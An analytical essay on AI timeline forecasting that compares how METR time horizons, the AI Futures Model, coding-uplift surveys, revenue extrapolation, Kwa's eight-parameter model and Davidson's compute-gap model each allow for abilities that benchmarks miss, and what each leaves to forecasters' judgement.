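Two of titotal's six curves have almost certainly failed. The 80% time horizon probably rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to about 2.4 hours in early 2026. That is a little over three doublings, compared with fewer than two on METR's seven-month trend. But the two curves, one of which used Jurkovic's median inputs for the simpler model, reach about 240 hours by mid-2026, which would take more than six further doublings.

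Such a test only works if people compare the data with a curve the model produced. The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a time-horizon graph that the model had not produced. In the graph each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. Members of the team plotted new AI systems on versions of this graph and presented the match as weak support for their forecast. After titotal objected, Lifland compared the graph with the model's simulation runs and agreed that it did not represent them well.

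For the other gaps, there is no trend to compare the estimates with. A benchmark for each milestone would provide one, but these would be expensive. Measuring an 80% success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 tasks. At the first milestone, each task would take a top expert a month, so having one person do each task once would take five years of work and cost about $1.4 million, at the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used.

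A large AI company could easily afford that, but the later milestones raise harder problems. Work from vague goals can't be scored automatically, so experts would have to judge every attempt. A benchmark for specialisation would have to use a company's unpublished projects, which outsiders could not inspect. Companies might also train their models on the new tasks or on similar ones. Scores would then rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure, which would create another gap.

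*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* proposes measuring AI's effect on AI research directly, by recording the share of tasks that AI speeds up by 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times. If AI speeds up a steadily wider range of tasks, the objections about hidden bottlenecks are probably wrong. If it speeds up some tasks a lot but the range stays the same, or people have to supervise it as closely as before, the forecast is too optimistic.

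This requires a full list of the tasks, and the essay's author knew of no serious attempt to write one. Lifland had worked through the sub-tasks while developing the scenario and did not think it was a great use of his time. He recommended a list by Epoch AI, but the author objected that it covers only the cycle of designing, running and analysing experiments, and leaves out work such as building datasets and training environments. AI companies are in the best position to write a full list, since they can see who does what and how long it takes.

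Even a complete record of when AI crossed each gap would provide limited evidence about Lifland's judgement. His range for engineering complexity, from half a month to 18 months, is compatible with most outcomes. The model's correlation of 0.7 between the gaps also makes them less informative than six separate tests. For n quantities with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the number of independent observations they are worth is:

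n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the six gaps that Lifland estimated directly, this is 6 / 4.5, or about 1.3. If all six took longer than his medians, that would be only slightly more surprising than a single independent estimate being too low.

Forecasters could get more observations by applying the method to several benchmarks that AI saturated years ago. For each one, they would list the gaps, estimate them and compare the total with what happened. But anyone writing such a list today knows which gaps turned out to matter, so a fair test would need lists written at the time, like the one Lifland posted in December 2024.

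## How else can a forecast allow for what benchmarks miss?

A forecaster who doesn't trust a list of gaps still has to allow for the abilities that benchmarks leave out. They can build this allowance into the score that AI must reach, a measurement of how much AI helps with real work, or the amount of computing power that companies still need, though each choice removes some guesses and adds others.

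### A higher bar on METR's tasks

The simpler model of April 2025 added no time for gaps. Instead, Lifland raised the median required time horizon by a factor of 20, from six months on real work (about 1,000 working hours) to ten years on METR's tasks (about 20,000). Lifland and Jurkovic give the six-month estimate an 80% interval from one week to 12 years.

The delay this causes depends on whether later doublings of the horizon take less time than earlier ones. The table starts from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and leaves out AI's help with research:

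| Each doubling takes | Months to reach six months of work | Months to reach ten years of work | Delay from the higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 32 | 37 | 5 |
| The same time | 54 | 73 | 19 |
| 10% more time than the last | 96 | 168 | 72 |

Lifland gave constant and accelerating doublings a 45% chance each. With constant doublings, the higher bar adds about as much time as the five gaps it replaces, whose medians add up to 17.6 months. (Both models allow for cost and speed separately.) The two are close partly by chance, since those gaps also have to cover the horizon's growth from about one month to six. With accelerating doublings, the higher bar adds only five months, so in nearly half of the runs his view of what METR's tasks leave out hardly affected the date.

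The factor of 20 combines several corrections. One is for the slowness of METR's testers, who took 5 to 18 times as long on issues in METR's own code as people who knew the code. Lifland expected this disadvantage to matter less on long projects, where a newcomer has time to learn. If it doesn't shrink, it could account for nearly all of the 20, leaving almost nothing for vague goals and poor feedback.

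The conversion also assumes that the untested abilities improve along with the horizon. In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) points out that companies can train AI on any task that a program can grade. If such training raises scores faster than real ability, the correct conversion factor will grow over time.

Existing measurements make 20 look reasonable but not well established. When METR asked maintainers to judge AI's code, the horizon was shorter than the one measured by the benchmark's tests, by about 6 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 times for GPT-5. A Redwood Research author guessed a factor of only two or three for work inside AI companies. The kind of task can matter even more, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software.

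It is also unclear what a ten-year horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve other people. Could an AI with a three-year horizon replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could it do the whole job alone? METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves a conversation with a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and Lifland's ten-year bar is 1,250 times that length.

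### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of its 2025 methods with one model, which has no RE-Bench step. The endpoint is now an "automated coder", AI so useful that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is weaker than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require a 30-fold advantage in speed and numbers.

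The model measures progress in effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency covers better algorithms and better data. If a company trains its next system with three times the computing power and uses methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

The forecasters plot METR's trend against effective compute instead of the date. They extend it to the time horizon they think an automated coder needs, which gives the effective compute required. A simulation then estimates when a company will have that much. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve, and the extra coding speeds up research. Limited computing power for experiments reduces the benefit, and each software improvement takes more research than the last. If investment slows, the company reaches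 the required level later, a delay that a trend plotted against dates would not include.

The required horizon still has to cover everything METR's tasks leave out. Lifland's median for it was about 125 years of work and Kokotajlo's was three years, for the same endpoint. The model also has an optional setting that adds a gap after AI reaches the required horizon, like the 2025 model's gap but measured in effective compute.

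Lifland's bar is much higher than the ten years he chose in April 2025, which was for an easier target. The higher bar delays his forecast less than it seems to, because he now gives 90% of his weight to curves on which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. His intuition, as he explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), is that someone who can finish a 100-year project already has nearly all the planning and error-correcting skill that a 500-year project needs, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate skills.

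To choose the rate, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the parameter. He then fitted the parameter to those answers, giving a little weight to past data. The new procedure is more careful than his choice in the 2025 model, where he used 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable, but it still measures his intuition.

A reader put a more basic objection to the forecasters. If late doublings of the time horizon are easy because they require little new ability, then the acceleration comes from how the horizon is measured. It wouldn't mean that AI was improving any faster, so it shouldn't bring the automated coder forward. One of the forecasters replied that a very long horizon is itself direct evidence that AI can automate coding. That is a fair reply if the required horizon is set correctly, but the objection is about where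 to set it. Anyone who adds acceleration for this reason should reconsider the required horizon as well.

### Why the dates moved by three to five years

With its parameters at their medians, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if doublings accelerate and September 2028 if they don't. The new model gave December 2031. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides up the larger difference, of about five years:

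| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it has automated coding | About 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Software progress also depends on computing power for experiments | About 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for how the horizon grows | About 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from two errors in the old model. It left out diminishing returns to software research, and it overestimated AI's contribution at intermediate stages. The interpolation bug accounts for about half of the second error. In the last row, 0.6 of the year comes from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters expected.

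Only the last row could reflect a change in the forecasters' view of what benchmarks miss. The other four years come from the rest of the model, where they had misjudged the inputs to AI research and how much AI would speed it up. Lifland then added about a year and a half to the new model's date for the automated coder, moving it from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

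Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. That saves a little over six months at four months per doubling, and less if doublings are getting shorter. The new doubling time probably mattered more. An AI with an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours needs nearly ten doublings to reach one year of work, and taking six weeks off each would save more than a year.

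Opus 4.6 therefore affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways, as a new point on the trend and as a reason to lower the bar. This makes sense if the model did better on real work than he expected from its horizon, because the conversion factor would then be smaller than he had thought. But he gave only his impression of this and no measurement.

### Measuring how much AI helps engineers

Kokotajlo had already written in December that he would rather extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, if the data existed. Engineers at AI companies work on vague requests in large codebases with colleagues who disagree, so a measurement of how much AI helps them includes those difficulties, and a forecast based on it needs no separate allowance for them.

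In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred way of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder needs, ahead of time horizon and revenue. The forecasters explained the idea with a simpler model that has three inputs. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

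Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
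| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |

Raising the uplift endpoint from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast. With time horizons, raising the bar from one year to 125 years takes seven doublings, or more than two years at a constant four months each. Using uplift therefore makes disagreement about the endpoint matter less. The larger uncertainty is then about the present uplift, and the last two rows of the table differ by two and a half years.

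Both of those values for today's uplift come from real sources. A METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, which would make the uplift for coding alone somewhat higher.

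The doubling time is also based on Anthropic's surveys, in which the average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's recent Mythos Preview model was above the company's long-term trend. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate uplift minus one by the same proportion, the estimate of today's uplift is wrong but the doubling time is still right. If their overstatement has been growing, the doubling time is wrong too.

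In February Thomas Kwa of METR, the first author of its time-horizon paper, argued that even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower forecast intervals than time horizons would. He reasoned that if AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation was rising too fast to fit forecast dates after about 2045. Lifland answered that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, and that nobody knew whether automation follows the curve Kwa had assumed. They agreed that uplift might plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

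By August, Lifland and his colleagues were giving it the most weight, mainly because its endpoint was clearer and its trend was closer to a plain exponential. The measurements had not improved much. METR had reported that it could no longer measure uplift properly because hardly any developers would give up AI for an experiment, which Lifland told Filan was "really sad".

Uplift also reflects only the gaps that already slow engineers down. If AI automates the easy half of the work first, a steady trend can continue until the remaining tasks mostly depend on judgement. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, thought that AI's poor reasoning about evidence and its unreliability in following people's intentions might become the bottleneck. Those problems have already held uplift down, but if they improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift would grow more slowly than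 the trend predicts. Faster coding can also speed up a product much less, as Demirer and colleagues found with releases.

### Extrapolating revenue

Customers pay for work they can use, so revenue also reflects some of what benchmarks miss. In December 2025, Kokotajlo was already giving some weight to a crude extrapolation of revenue. AI Futures Project started with a leading AI company's revenue of about $20 billion a year, extrapolated growth of 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

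The August version relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess what revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. Relating revenue to the index instead of the date lets the forecast slow down if data-centre construction slows down.

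Nobody has a good argument for a particular revenue threshold. If revenue grows by a factor of five to seven a year, the forecasters' median for the current rate, a threshold ten times as high delays the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training. An AI can earn a lot by doing routine work very cheaply, which would raise the forecast without closing any of the gaps that matter for AI research.

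### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa wrote his own model in about 15 hours, partly because the AI Futures Project's was so large. His model, presented in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa mainly objected that one of the 33, which controls how quickly later doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter precisely.

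The range depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, removing the acceleration entirely delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034, but only to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months. The complaint is still fair, because the parameter that Lifland set from intuition can matter more than everything METR has measured.

Kwa left time horizons out. His model links the share of AI research that AI can automate directly to effective compute, with an S-curve:

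share automated = 1 / (1 + (E / effective compute)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work, and v sets how steeply automation rises. People do the rest at their own speed, so research labour becomes 1 / (1 − share) times as productive, as in Amdahl's law, where share is the fraction of the work that AI has automated. Kwa assumed that this fraction was 25% to 50% in January 2026, which implies that research labour was 1.33 to 2 times as productive.

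Here v takes the place of the gaps. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute at the low end and 67 times as much at the high end. Going from 37.5% to 99% takes about five such steps. By his figures, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from hardware. If that pace held, AI would reach 99% automation in early 2029 with the low value of 1/v and in mid-2034 with the high one.

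In the full model, AI speeds up research, but software gets harder to improve and computing power later grows more slowly. Its median is in 2032. Several of Kwa's assumptions push the date later. He left out accelerating horizons, and he assumed that AI never automates all the work and that no amount of automated work can make up for the work people still have to do. The median moved past 2036 only with both a slow rise in automation and strongly diminishing returns.

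Fewer parameters make the model easier to check, but Kwa calls his values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. The model also assumes that in the upper part of the S-curve, each step in effective compute automates the same fraction of the remaining work, so going from 98% to 99% is about as hard as going from 96% to 98%. If the last few per cent consists of setting priorities and judging unclear results, and AI improves slowly at those, the data from 2026 would not show it.

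### A gap measured in compute

The researcher Tom Davidson used a gap in effective compute before any of these models existed. According to AI Futures Project, his Full Takeoff Model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up the research, which shortens the time needed to close the rest of the gap.

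Davidson's model is close to a benchmarks-and-gaps model, but it measures the gap in effective compute instead of time. If effective compute had grown 13-fold a year in 2024, Lifland's 42.5 months of gaps would equal a roughly 9,000-fold increase at that rate. Davidson's gap starts when AI can do a fifth of the work, so he doesn't need a saturated benchmark, but somebody has to judge when AI has reached that point.

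Kwa's S-curve implies a gap of the same kind. Going from 20% to 99% automation takes about 8,000 times as much effective compute at his low value of 1/v and about 80 billion times as much at his high one. At 13-fold growth a year, these increases would take 3.5 and 10 years. Because effective compute has been growing so fast, a ten-million-fold uncertainty in the gap still leaves a usable range of dates. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same range would spread over decades.

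Davidson also needs a figure for the effective compute of AI that can do everything. He took it from estimates of the computation needed to train something like a human brain, a method Ajeya Cotra had used in 2020 to reach a median of 2050. His model first gave 2040 for AGI. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because the date moved when these inputs grew faster than he expected, the change isn't evidence that he estimated the gap itself correctly. GATE, a similar later model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

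### What each method leaves to judgement

| Method | Main data | Left to judgement | Most recent median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bar (Lifland, 2025) | METR's time horizons | The factor of 20; whether doublings get shorter | Superhuman coder: February 2029 |
| AI Futures Model with time horizons | METR's horizons; growth in computing power and staff | Required horizon; how fast doublings get easier | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
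| Uplift | Staff surveys and METR's developer study | Today's uplift and its doubling time | Automated coder: about May 2028, with Kokotajlo's inputs |
| Revenue | AI companies' revenue and Epoch's index | Revenue at the endpoint; how soon growth slows | Automated coder: close to the uplift date, for Kokotajlo |
| METR's eight-parameter model | Growth in computing power and software; rough uplift | How steeply automation rises | 99% of AI research: 2032 |
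| Davidson's compute gap | Growth in computing power and algorithms | Size of the gap; the comparison with the brain | AGI: late 2020s or early 2030s |

Overall, the August update left the AI Futures Project's dates slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue had given him nearly the same date, which made him a little more confident. He said he had chosen the inputs without working out in his head the dates they would produce. But he chose all the inputs himself, the three versions share the same projections of computing power and staff, and the forecasters admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs. Halstead trusted the agreement less. He thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was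 overconfident, and lowered it to 60%.

New data may not settle the matter soon. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and test on people. Nobody would then know whether horizons were still growing steadily or had started rising much faster. Lifland told AXRP that forecasters ought to have a more reliable trend to extrapolate as AGI gets closer, but that every specific one was "looking a bit rough". Time horizons now exceed what METR's tasks can measure, and developers won't work without AI for long enough to measure uplift. Revenue is much easier to measure, but it is the least direct evidence of whether AI can do an engineer's job.
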